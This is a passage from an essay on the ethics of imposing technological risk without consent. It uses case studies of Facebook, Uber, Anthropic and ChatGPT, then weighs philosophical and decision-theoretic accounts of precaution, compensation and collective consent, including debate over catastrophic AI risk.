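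Privacy advocates asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate, and the commission declined to comment, according to Discover's *Facebook Experiments on Users, Faces Blowback*. The lead author, Adam Kramer, apologized for the way the paper had described the research and for any anxiety it had caused, though Time noted that he also defended the study. Facebook was asking forgiveness two and a half years after the experiment, and only because it had published the results. It later introduced stricter internal review.

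### Uber and the death of Elaine Herzberg

In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without the testing permit that California required. The permit cost $150, and about twenty companies had one. Uber argued that it did not need one because a human sat behind the wheel. Within a week the state cancelled the registrations of Uber's sixteen cars, and Uber moved them to Arizona. Governor Doug Ducey publicly welcomed them and contrasted his state with California, which he described as over-regulated.

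On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded what it had recorded of her movement. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings. When the software identified the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second because Uber had built in a pause to reduce false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the computer was driving.

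The last safeguard was the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, who was looking at her phone. The Safety Board named her inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety management and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors. Some months before, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an Uber manager, had warned executives by email that the test cars were routinely having accidents.

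Uber reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but they charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber changed the software, kept the Volvo's automatic braking on and put a second operator back in the car. Software companies are good at quick repairs like these, and Uber could have made all of them before the crash.

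In a sense, Uber had permission in Arizona, because an elected governor had invited it. But this was at best a weak form of collective consent, and Herzberg had no say in it. Driverless cars may one day save thousands of lives, but developing them did not require testing with emergency braking turned off.

### Copied books and the Anthropic settlement

AI developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, most of which they took without asking. Dash (2025) complains in *The Internet of Consent* that he never agreed to this use of his website, and that on the modern internet "nobody asks for anything, they just take it". Book authors had a stronger legal claim because they could prove who owned their books.

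In 2024 the writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued the AI company Anthropic, which had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books and later bought and scanned millions of printed ones. According to Judge William Alsup's ruling of June 2025, the company did not buy books at first because it wanted to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a "legal/practice/business slog". Hopper had the same complaint about getting permission, but she did not propose taking anyone's property.

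Alsup held that training the models on the authors' books was fair use, and that Anthropic could lawfully buy printed books, cut them up, scan them and keep the digital copies in place of the paper ones. Fair use is the exception in American copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's agreement. But he held that it did not excuse downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library, whatever the company did with them afterwards, and he ordered a trial on those copies. The authors had not claimed that the chatbot gave users infringing copies of their work, so he did not rule on that.

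Anthropic settled before the trial for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and agreed to destroy the pirated files. Alsup gave preliminary approval in September 2025. The settlement covers only past conduct, grants no licence for future training and does not require Anthropic to withdraw any model.

The sum was very large for a copyright case, but it was less than one per cent of the $183 billion at which investors had valued Anthropic that same month. A rival that had spent years negotiating with publishers might have ended up in a worse position despite behaving better. The authors got paid, but under Alsup's reasoning they had no right to stop a company from training on a copy it had lawfully bought.

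### ChatGPT, and whether use is consent

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". The company said it wanted feedback on the system's strengths and weaknesses, and warned that the chatbot sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers. Although the label suggests a small trial, a million people signed up within five days, and by one widely repeated estimate the service had 100 million users after two months. Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late* cites OpenAI's figure of 900 million weekly users in February 2026.

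Some people take those numbers as consent. They argue that nobody forces anyone to open a chatbot, and that hundreds of millions of adults return every week because they find it useful. This argument from revealed preference has some force, since a student who asks for help with an essay knows roughly what she is getting and can stop.

In the 2024 Vox article *AI companies are trying to build god. Shouldn't they get our permission first?*, Sigal Samuel rejected the idea that people consent to AI development by using AI products. She argued that consent has to be informed, and that many users know little about the costs of these systems. Others use them because they fear falling behind at work. She also distinguished using a current chatbot from agreeing to its maker's larger project of building a machine that outperforms people at almost everything. Her last point is the most persuasive,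 since buying a train ticket does not mean endorsing the railway's plans to expand.

Even perfectly informed users could only accept risks to themselves. Within a week of ChatGPT's launch, Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, banned answers written with it because so many were wrong but looked right, and volunteers could not check them fast enough. In February 2023 the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped taking submissions after machine-written stories flooded in. Its editors had not chosen to use a chatbot, but they had to deal with the stories other people produced with one.

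Nine hundred million is also only about a ninth of the world's population. In Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires*, Steven Boykey Sidley quotes the technology critic Tristan Harris, who says that six people are deciding the future of eight billion without asking them. In September 2026, Émile Torres wrote in Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* that OpenAI and Anthropic had never asked the public whether it wanted their chatbots. That is fair about the decision to release them, but both companies have consulted members of the public about how a chatbot should behave.

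### Which conditions held

| Condition | Facebook's experiment | Uber's road tests | Anthropic's copied books | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company can repair a mistake quickly | Yes, by restoring the feed | The software, yes | It can delete the files, but trained models remain | It can change the model, but not recall text already in circulation |
| The harm is small and reversible | Probably for most people; nobody checked individuals | No | Mostly financial, so money can make up for much of it | For many everyday errors; unsettled for wider effects |
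| The people exposed chose the risk | They chose Facebook, not the experiment | Herzberg did not | No | Users partly did; others did not |
| They can make the company answer for it | Hardly, since most never knew | Her family could, but she could not | Yes, through copyright | Only where they can trace a harm and have a legal claim |

The condition software companies mention most is that mistakes are cheap to repair. This was at least partly true in every case, but it did little for Herzberg. The power to make the company pay protected people better, but they had it only where the law had already given them a claim. Facebook's users had only a clause in a policy that Facebook wrote, whereas the authors had copyright. Statutory damages could have reached $150,000 a book if a jury found the infringement wilful, so Anthropic had good reason to settle.

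## Can people consent to a technology?

The writers who sued Anthropic had a strong claim because copyright already gave them a right over their books. Many philosophers think people have a similar right over their own safety. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, notes that these philosophers extend the right against harm to cover the risk of harm. If they are correct, a company that puts someone in danger without her agreement wrongs her even if she is never harmed.

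Taken literally, this right would forbid almost everything people do. Anyone who drives through a town slightly raises each resident's chance of being killed by a car, and anyone who makes toast might start a fire that spreads next door. A driver could not ask every resident, and a single refusal would be enough to forbid the trip. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. But if nobody has such a right and only the total of benefits and harms counts, a company may expose a few people to any level of danger, provided enough others gain.

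An imaginary power plant shows how the main answers differ. It has 100,000 neighbours and, each year, a one-in-a-million chance of killing each of them. Half of them save, say, $100 a year each on electricity, and the other half get no benefit. Expected deaths are 0.1 a year, or about one every ten years. If the neighbours' risks are independent, the chance that the plant kills at least one of them is about 63 per cent over ten years and more than 99 per cent over fifty.

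### Adding up the benefits

Regulators often use risk-cost-benefit analysis, in which they list the effects of a decision, convert them into money and add them up. Suppose they value preventing a death at $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use. The plant's risk then costs $1 million a year and its cheap power is worth $5 million. Leaving other costs aside, they should approve it.

This sum ignores how risks and benefits are distributed. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives the example of a gas leak in a chemical factory (Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*). The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who would have a 90 per cent chance of dying, or release the gas and expose 10,000 people nearby to a one-in-a-thousand chance each of dying. Sending the repairman leads to 0.9 expected deaths, and releasing the gas leads to ten. Hansson thinks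 a rational manager may still refuse to send the repairman, because it would be unfair to him.

*A Defense of Risk-Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Shrader-Frechette, 2005) replies that the method doesn't require analysts to count everyone's risk equally. They can give extra weight to risks that fall unfairly, or an infinite penalty to any violation of rights. At the plant, they would have to multiply the risk to people without cheap power by more than nine before the costs exceeded $5 million. An infinite penalty would rule out the plant, but it would also rule out every car, so the problem of paralysis returns. The reply shows that the method need not be unfair, but somebody still has to choose the weights, because the method doesn't determine them.

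### Nozick on prohibition and compensation

The American libertarian Robert Nozick held that no total benefit can override a person's rights, so he had to face the problem of paralysis. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, asked how small the chance of violating someone's rights can be and still count as a violation. He rejected setting a threshold below which risks can be ignored, because his tradition treats the theft of even a penny or a pin as a violation. He saw no principled basis for a minimum probability if there is no minimum harm.

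Thresholds are also awkward to apply. Hansson reports that the usual proposals for a negligible lifetime risk of death are one in 100,000 and one in a million. The plant's yearly risk of one in a million adds up to about seven in 100,000 for a neighbour who lives there for seventy years, which exceeds both thresholds. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, a 2016 article, concludes that the problem seems fatal to the right unless somebody can adequately explain where the threshold lies.

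Smith tries to defend the right by changing what counts as a risk. He distinguishes how probable a harm is from how abnormal the events leading to it would be. A slice of toast would kill the neighbour only if several things went wrong in unusual ways. Smoke from the plant could kill someone even when everything is working normally, so this approach might rule out the smoke but allow an equally small chance of an explosion.

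Nozick instead considered whether society should forbid a risky act, allow it if the actor compensates anyone he injures, or allow it if he compensates everyone he endangers. He did not want to allow every act as long as victims are compensated. If anyone could break your arm as long as he paid you for it, you would live in fear, and people who were frightened but never attacked would get nothing. The attacker would also keep all the gain from the exchange, though his victim might have demanded more money if asked first. But forbidding every risky act would leave people hardly any freedom, so Nozick thought some should be allowed with compensation.

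Nozick applied the same idea to people harmed by a ban. An epileptic whom the law bars from driving, for example, should get help with his taxi fares. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that he used this idea to justify the state itself. He argued that a dominant protection agency may stop people from enforcing their own rights in dangerous ways, but has to compensate them.

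On the regulators' figures, a fair payment to each person the plant endangers would be one-millionth of $10 million, or $10 a year. Customers already save ten times that. Paying the other 50,000 neighbours would cost $500,000 a year, which the plant could recover from its customers while still leaving them better off. The neighbours would have a much better deal than they have now, but nobody has asked whether they would accept $10, and some would surely refuse. Nozick acknowledged how hard risk was for a theory of natural rights, and he did not have a complete answer.

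### Permission and forgiveness as legal rules

Two American lawyers, Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed, showed in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972) that the law can protect the same right in different ways. Under a property rule, anyone who wants to take what you have must buy it at a price you accept. Under a liability rule, they may take it without asking but must pay a price that a court sets. The law can also make a right inalienable, so that you may not sell it.

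A property rule requires people to get permission before they harm what someone else owns, while a liability rule lets them go ahead without permission if they pay an officially set amount. The French decree of 1810 left farmers near the soda works with a liability rule, because they could win money for damage to their vines but could not stop the fumes.

Calabresi and Melamed favoured liability rules where bargaining is too difficult. If a town wants to make a park out of land that belongs to 1,000 people, each owner can hold out for an inflated price, and the sale may fail even though everybody could have gained. Bargaining over accidents is even harder, since a driver would have to negotiate with every pedestrian before leaving home. At the plant, a property rule would let any one of 100,000 neighbours veto the project or demand a fortune for agreeing. Under a liability rule, the plant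 opens and pays about $1 million a year in damages on average, if courts also value a life at $10 million.

That average assumes someone can trace each death to the plant, which is as unlikely for a common cancer as it was for Brooks's skin-cancer patients. Hansson gives a rule of thumb that studies of disease reliably detect only increases of about 10 per cent or more. For a disease that kills one person in ten, an increase of one percentage point in lifetime risk may therefore go unnoticed, and the plant adds less than a hundredth of that. A regulator could avoid this problem by charging the company for the risk instead of the deaths.

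Money also can't repair every loss. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes that it is wrong to risk a harm that is reparable in principle but too large for anyone to realistically repair, such as a spill too big to clean up. Calabresi and Melamed also did not want liability rules to apply everywhere. You would hardly own your car if a thief could keep it by paying its market value.

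### What people would have agreed to

If a company cannot get everyone's actual agreement, perhaps it is enough that they would have agreed under fair conditions. The best-known version of this idea comes from John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Behind the veil, a neighbour of the plant has an even chance of being a customer, so on average she gains $50 a year and bears a risk worth $10.

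The economist John Harsanyi thought a rational person would choose the option with the best average outcome, so the imaginary neighbour would accept the plant. Rawls thought she would choose the option that made the worst position as good as possible. The worst position here belongs to someone who gets no cheap power and dies, so she would refuse. This is a crude use of Rawls, who meant his rule for a society's basic institutions, not for single power plants. Hansson's criticism still applies to both arguments, because the verdict depends entirely on which attitude to risk the philosopher gives the neighbour, and her agreement adds nothing.

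T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), doesn't use a veil of ignorance. On this view, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and each person's objections are considered separately. Slightly lower bills for a million people therefore can't be added together to outweigh one person's death.

Contractualists disagree about when to assess the objections. On the *ex ante* view, they do so beforehand, when the worst-placed neighbour can complain only of a one-in-a-million risk. A customer who would lose $100 under a ban has the stronger complaint, so the plant may open. On the *ex post* view, they consider the objection of a person who will eventually die, even if nobody yet knows who that is. About five people will die over fifty years, and on this view a higher electricity bill cannot outweigh a death.

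The *ex post* view seems to forbid far too much, including ordinary roads. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) argues that the view is still tenable and looks for a way to avoid this problem. The *ex ante* view, by contrast, seems to allow too much. Suppose a virus will kill a million children unless doctors perform a fatal experiment on one of them, chosen by lottery. Before the draw, the plan greatly improves every child's chances of survival. But once the doctors have drawn a name, they have to kill a particular child who gains nothing.

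Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) discusses this case and answers that the doctors must be able to justify each step to each person when they take it. The lottery fails that test, but the plant passes because its operator never reaches a point at which he knowingly kills a particular person. Scanlon later moved towards this *ex ante* view. On this view, if the plant kills a neighbour, his widow can be told only that his odds had been good. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) argues that the view cannot explain why victims of useful but risky practices should get compensation.

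### Staying and using

John Locke argued in 1689 that a person can consent to a government tacitly, even just by travelling on its roads. David Hume replied in 1748 that this was like saying a man consents to a captain's authority by staying on a ship, even though he was carried aboard asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea.

Hume's reply applies well to people who lived near the plant before it opened. They can sell their houses and leave, but the plant may have lowered the price. Someone who moves in later, knows the risk and pays less rent has come much closer to choosing it. The customers have at least taken a benefit, though buying cheap electricity shows consent to the danger only if they know about it and could easily have bought power elsewhere. For the 50,000 people who get nothing, staying at home is the only thing they have done that could be mistaken for acceptance.

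Snyder Caron and Gupta (2020), in *The Social Contract for AI*, apply a similar idea to artificial intelligence. They suggest that a social contract arises when enough of society agrees to adopt a technology, ideally after people have tried it and found it useful. They add that adoption by stealth or with poor disclosure breaks this contract. This is a reasonable account of why a technology becomes accepted, but "sufficient consensus" leaves out the people who did not agree, and wide use is weak evidence of consent.

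### Hansson's fair exchange of risks

Hansson starts by granting everyone a right not to face risks from other people, then looks for conditions that override it. His first rule, that the benefit must outweigh the risk, fails because the whole benefit could go to someone else. His second requires that the person at risk gain more than she risks, which would stop all traffic because she gains nothing from strangers' journeys. So he lets people exchange equal risks, as drivers do when each accepts danger from the others in return for being able to drive.

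He then extends the exchange to risks of different kinds. You may live beside a factory whose product you never use, while someone far away puts up with the fumes from a factory whose product you buy. Such a social system can benefit both of you, but it can also contain a protected class and a class of workers in dangerous jobs who are only slightly better off than they would be outside society. Hansson therefore also requires the system to be fair. His final rule allows a person to be exposed to a risk only as "part of an equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to that person's advantage.

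The plant by itself fails this test for half its neighbours. It might pass if those neighbours get their own cheap heating from a gas terminal in someone else's town. But the owner of almost any plant could make it look fair by pointing to a large enough system, and Hansson, who calls the proposal preliminary, does not say how to decide what the system includes. Still, Hansson is right to look beyond single projects. In *Just Social Risk Imposition and the Demand for Fair Risk Sharing*, Cai (2022) makes the related point that many common risks are by-products of the institutions a society has chosen.

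Hansson acknowledges that nobody in his system has to have agreed to it. In medicine, informed consent lets a single patient veto the advice of many doctors, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. Hansson argued in a 2006 article that engineering projects cannot work this way, because nobody can identify precisely who is affected or give each of them a veto. He would not call anything weaker informed consent, since it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out" (quoted in Häggström 2025, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*). He also objected that asking for consent presents people with a finished plan when they should have helped draw up the alternatives.

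### Engineering as a social experiment

Mike Martin, a philosopher, and Roland Schinzinger, an engineer, tried harder to keep consent as a requirement. In *Ethics in Engineering* (1983) they argued that every engineering project is an experiment on the public, because engineers work with incomplete knowledge and learn how a product behaves only once people use it. The Paris gas companies, which learned about their pipes by running them, fit this description. Martin and Schinzinger concluded that engineers owe the public what researchers owe their subjects. Where individuals cannot each give consent, they accepted consent by proxy, in which engineers share the relevant information widely and a group with the same interests and risks as the people affected consents for them.

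The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel turned the idea into sixteen conditions in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016). Several limit the damage from ignorance by requiring engineers to contain the hazards, start small, monitor the results, avoid locking society into the technology, and be able and willing to stop. Others require fair shares of the benefits, protection for vulnerable people, and repair or compensation for harm. He replaces individual consent with requirements that the subjects know about the experiment, that a democratically legitimate body approve it, and that the subjects be able to influence how it runs and withdraw from it.

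The plant's owner could meet many of these conditions by opening one small unit and publishing its emissions. He would have to measure the smoke, because 0.1 deaths a year is too few to detect by counting. Withdrawal is the hardest condition to meet, since a neighbour can withdraw only by moving away. Van de Poel meant the conditions to guide debate and did not expect every project to satisfy all of them. This flexibility keeps the framework usable, but it also lets a developer drop the condition that matters most to someone who wants to refuse.

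### Having no say

A neighbour might object less to the size of the risk than to someone else's power to decide it for her. In *Ethical risk for AI*, Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) distinguish between the people who decide on a risk, those who benefit from it and those who bear it. When a company decides and benefits while others bear the danger, it has less reason to be careful.

They combine this with an idea from republican political theory, in which domination means power over others that no effective rules constrain. Following Maheshwari and Nyholm, they say that someone who imposes a risk on others dominates them when they depend on him, have less power than he does, and cannot limit what he exposes them to. In their example, a robotaxi's passengers chose the ride and can hold the company accountable, while other road users can keep the car off their streets only by campaigning for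 a ban. Elaine Herzberg was in that second position when Uber's car hit her in Tempe.

On this view, the plant wrongs its neighbours if the owner alone decides how much smoke it emits, even if the risk is one in a million. The same smoke would be acceptable if a regulator enforced a limit and the neighbours could hold the regulator accountable. That seems a real difference that expected deaths do not capture. The account is less convincing where Douglas and colleagues rely on the developer's own ethical responsibilities to prevent domination. A duty that only the company enforces leaves the neighbours dependent on its goodwill, which is what the republican theorists objected to. A regulator's limits can also be weak, as they were in Arizona, and nobody has said exactly how much control is enough.

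### A risk to everyone

In August 2025 the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström raised the question of consent about OpenAI's forthcoming model GPT-5. He imagined a taxi driver who sees a bridge starting to lift and asks his passengers whether to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse, but the driver at least asked them, whereas Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked few or none of the eight billion people he might, in Häggström's view, be endangering.

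Häggström nevertheless rejects an individual veto. If each person could block any project that affected her, he writes, technological progress would stop, and under any weaker rule some people would be affected without having agreed. He instead wants "democratically legitimate collective consent" through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his view, neither condition was met when he wrote. He adds that people deserve a vote even if AI never threatens their lives, because the companies' plans would transform work and society if they succeeded.

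Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of an AI model killing everyone means 8,000 expected deaths, though he doubts that such sums can settle the matter. Each person faces the same odds that a neighbour of the plant faces in a year. But the plant will almost certainly kill someone eventually, whereas the model will almost certainly kill nobody. If the model does kill, liability is useless because there will be no survivors to compensate. The *ex post* contractualist's complaint also changes, since there is probably no victim to make it.

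Häggström thinks the real risk is much larger than that. He puts it in double-digit percentages, though other researchers dispute this and he accepts that no reliable estimates exist. People also differ in how much risk they would accept. Häggström cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would tolerate a 2 per cent chance that AI ends humanity because he thinks AI might prevent other disasters. Aaronson can accept that risk only for himself, but taking it would expose everyone else too.

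Voting would give people some control over such a decision, but no electorate covers the whole world. American voters could approve a model that endangers Kenyans, who would have no more say than before. Elections also cover taxes, schools and other issues, so a government could win even if most voters didn't support its AI policy. Häggström's proposal is still the more practical of the two he considers, as long as nobody treats a majority vote as consent from the minority.

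### Where the verdicts part

Giving every neighbour of the plant cheap power satisfies different critics than giving the neighbours a vote.

| Position | The plant as described | If all 100,000 get cheap power | If a majority can close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total benefit | Open it | Open it | No change |
| A veto for each neighbour | Closed unless everyone agrees | One refusal still closes it | No change |
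| Nozick's compensation in advance | Open it if those without cheap power are paid | Probably open it | No change |
| Liability rule | Open it and pay for deaths that someone can trace | No change | No change |
| *Ex ante* contractualism | Probably open it | Open it | No change |
| *Ex post* contractualism | Probably keep it closed | Probably keep it closed | No change |
| Hansson's fair system | Only if the other half gain elsewhere | Open it if the shares are fair | No change by itself |
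| Non-domination | Wrong if the owner alone sets the risk | Still wrong | Acceptable if the vote gives real control |
| Democratic consent | Not without a vote | Still needs a vote | Open it if the majority agrees |

If all 100,000 neighbours voted according to their own bills and safety, the vote would be tied, with the 50,000 customers in favour and the 50,000 who get nothing against. The owner could win by offering cheap electricity to one more person, and the remaining 49,999 would have to accept the result.

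## When should the innovator bear the burden of proof?

Unlike the neighbours of the imaginary power plant, nobody knows the odds of harm from most new products at first, so a regulator has to decide what to do without them. Decision theorists approach this by asking how bad each possible mistake would be.

### Two mistakes and a threshold

A regulator can restrict a safe product (a false positive, which costs F) or allow a harmful one (a false negative, which costs N). Let p be the probability that the product is harmful. Restricting it is a mistake only if it is safe, so the expected cost of restricting is (1 − p) × F. Allowing it is a mistake only if it is harmful, so the expected cost of allowing is p × N. The regulator should restrict the product when p × N is larger than (1 − p) × F, which simplifies to:

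p > F / (F + N)

If a missed harm and a needless ban are equally bad, a regulator should ban a technology only when the probability of harm exceeds 50 per cent. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times worse than a wrongful release, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt exceeds 10/11, or about 91 per cent. For a chemical, a missed harm might be a hundred times worse than a needless ban, in which case a regulator should ban it when the probability of harm exceeds 1/101, or about 1 per cent.

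These thresholds are standards of proof, but they also affect who carries the burden. Suppose the research money runs out when the probability of harm is 5 per cent. The product stays on sale and its critics lose if the threshold is 91 per cent, but it stays off the market and its maker loses if the threshold is 1 per cent.

Brian Tomasik, in *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, prefers this kind of calculation to any fixed presumption. He imagines two pesticides, each studied only once, where the evidence gives pesticide A a 90 per cent chance of causing cancer and pesticide B a 40 per cent chance. A regulator who assumed the worst about both would spend as much effort controlling B as A, which Tomasik thinks is plainly wrong. If missing a carcinogen is as bad as restricting a safe pesticide, the regulator should restrict A and allow B. But if missing a carcinogen is a hundred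 times worse, both pesticides are far above the threshold for restriction. Using expected values can therefore lead to rules about as strict as the ones Tomasik criticises.

Whoever uses the formula has to supply the numbers. The probability is often little better than a guess, and the maker and the neighbours will disagree about F and N.

### When to test first

A regulator can also delay a product while somebody tests it. Let H be the harm a dangerous product would do before anyone noticed and withdrew it, and q the chance that a test would find the danger first. Testing before sale then prevents p × q × H of harm on average. It costs C, the price of the test, plus the yearly benefit B for each of the D years of delay. Testing first is worthwhile when:

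p × q × H > B × D + C

This assumes that the test never condemns a safe product. If it sometimes did, waiting would cost more.

Two hypothetical products show how much the answer can vary. One is a new red food colouring that might give children hives. Parents would notice within weeks, and the hives would clear up once the children stopped eating it. The other is a fuel additive that saves a little petrol but leaves a residue in soil and drinking water for decades.

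| | Food colouring | Fuel additive |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is harmful (p) | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that the test finds the harm (q) | 80% | 50% |
| Harm before withdrawal takes effect (H) | $20 million | $100 billion |
| Benefit per year (B) | $2 million | $200 million |
| Delay (D) | 2 years | 3 years |
| Cost of the test (C) | $1 million | $50 million |
| Expected harm avoided by testing | $0.8 million | $2.5 billion |
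| Total cost of testing first | $5 million | $650 million |

The colouring should go on sale now, with its maker compensating anyone who gets hives from it. The additive should wait, even though it is worth a hundred times as much per year and is no more likely to be harmful. The main difference is that any harm from the additive would continue after people stopped using it.

Testing the additive before it is sold is worth the wait only if the test has at least a 13 per cent chance of finding the harm. If the chance is lower, the additive could still be harmful, and the regulator would have to decide on poor evidence whether to allow or ban it. A ban would avoid $5 billion of expected harm but give up about $6 billion of benefits over thirty years, so small changes in the guesses behind these figures would reverse the decision.

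### Aspirin and the car

People who defend the presumption of safety often argue that regulators underestimate the harm of wrongly judging a technology dangerous. Herman Kahn, the American futurist who co-founded the Hudson Institute, and his colleagues there thought most people would rather be responsible for a mistake of omission, made by failing to act, than a mistake of commission, made by acting, even if the omission did much more damage. They thought this was especially true of people who already lived comfortably. Poorer people, they wrote, want aspirins and cars and will take great risks to get them.

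Aspirin can cause stomach bleeding even in small amounts, and ulcers or other serious effects in larger ones. In the 1970s, scientists still knew little about how it worked. Kahn and his colleagues, writing at the time, argued that a company introducing aspirin then would probably fail to get approval, and that the public would lose one of its most useful drugs.

This is a good argument against requiring drugs to have no side effects. It is weaker against a regulator who compares a drug's benefits with its harms, as regulators do when they approve chemotherapy. The record of drug approval can help answer the separate questions of whether regulators weigh the two correctly and how many people die while they decide.

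Kahn and his colleagues also imagined that American officials had studied the car in 1890 and correctly predicted more than 50,000 deaths a year and perhaps a million injuries. They thought officials who believed the study would never have approved the car. Yet Americans in the 1970s accepted those deaths, because low speed limits could have prevented most of them. Bermuda limited drivers to 20 miles an hour and had almost no fatal accidents except those involving cyclists.

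But the officials in this story seem to have counted the deaths and left out the benefits. They also had more choices than approving the car or banning it. An accurate forecast in 1890 could have led to driving tests, safer roads and seat belts decades earlier. By the 1970s Americans had built their suburbs around the car, so their acceptance of traffic deaths is poor evidence of what they would have chosen in 1890.

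*Reject the Precautionary Principle, a Threat to Technological Progress*, a short paper by Gregory Conko for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, makes a related point about the risks of older products. A safer pesticide can't prevent injuries while regulators keep it off the market and farmers keep using the old one. Conko is right that the harms of a false positive should include those injuries. He also wants regulators, where possible, to show by "clear and convincing evidence" that a product does more harm than good before they restrict it. Lawyers often put that standard at about 75 per cent. By the threshold formula, this treats a needless restriction as three times as bad as a missed harm, which is hard to defend for the fuel additive.

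### Learning by trial and error

Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that people cannot know in advance which technologies are safe. They find out by trying them and correcting their mistakes. He criticised regulators who demand "trial without error", because a society that permits no errors also stops learning. He wanted societies to build the wealth and skill to cope with dangers nobody foresaw, which he called resilience, and to rely on prevention mainly when they understand a danger well.

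Wildavsky's theory works well for the food colouring. The maker can sell it in one city, doctors can spot the hives, and everyone learns something useful with little harm done. But learning from an error requires people to notice it, identify its cause and still be able to correct it. With the fuel additive, they might not notice for twenty years, and by then they couldn't get the residue out of the groundwater.

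The transhumanist philosopher Max More turned a similar preference for experiment into a rule, the proactionary principle. He wants people to judge risks by the available science rather than popular fears, count the opportunities a restriction would eliminate, and keep restrictions in proportion to the danger. Apart from the dismissal of popular fears, most of this fits the two formulas. But More also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a restriction. That would be reasonable if restrictions usually did more harm than they prevented, but it makes no sense to assume this for every product. More's rule reverses Brower's rule about guilty technologies and has the same weakness.

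### Does precaution forbid everything?

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, raised a more basic objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, and coal smoke kills people too. A rule against any possible harm would therefore forbid both building the reactor and refusing to build it. Sunstein thought people fail to see this because they concentrate on a few vivid risks and forget the ones they already live with.

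Tomasik gives an example in which precaution prolongs a known danger. Paper mills once bleached paper with chlorine, which produced dioxin, a potent carcinogen. In the example, a chemist offers the mills an untested bleach that works as well and costs the same. Its by-products are probably less dangerous than dioxin, because few substances are that bad. But a regulator who assumes the worst about anything untested has no reason to let the mills switch.

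Sunstein's objection succeeds against a rule that forbids every risk, but the best-known statements of the precautionary principle are more moderate. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. Under this principle, a government can't insist on near-certain proof before it acts, but it doesn't have to act at any particular probability. The word "cost-effective" also lets governments count the cost of a needless restriction.

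In January 1998, 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and issued a statement that went further. They called for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect, and they put the burden of proof on the activity's proponent. They did not limit precaution to serious damage or mention cost, so Sunstein's objection is stronger against them. But they also wanted an open and democratic process that includes the people affected and compares all the alternatives, including no action. A regulator who followed that part of the statement would compare the reactor with the coal plant.

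Sunstein himself accepted special precautions against catastrophes, provided that people also consider what the precautions cost.

### Harm that cannot be undone

Delaying a product by a year usually means losing a year of its benefits, whereas a product that contaminates groundwater may cause harm for generations. A company that waits can still sell the product later, but nobody can restore the clean groundwater if the company sells now and the product contaminates it. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". It is a reason to wait even when selling now looks slightly better on average, as long as people expect to learn more about the product's risks in the meantime.

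Delay can also do irreversible harm. Patients whom a drug would have saved can die while regulators are still studying it. So regulators have to compare the permanent harm a technology might cause with the permanent harm that delaying it might cause.

Tomasik thinks this comparison favours caution with technologies unlike any before them. His example is molecular nanotechnology, or building things atom by atom. If it works, he writes, people can use it for billions of years, so there is no hurry, but if it goes wrong, the damage could last indefinitely. Waiting could still harm sick people whom the technology might cure. He also accepts that careful developers can't wait too long if reckless ones will go ahead without them, and he would rather solve this through agreements like those on arms control.

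Waiting for problems to appear has another drawback, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980): "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people know what is wrong with a technology, so many depend on it that it is hard to change.

The Collingridge dilemma affects both parts of the testing calculation. Before the fuel additive goes on sale, a laboratory may have only a small chance of detecting its effects. Ten years later, chemists can measure the residue in wells, but car makers may have already designed their engines to need the additive.

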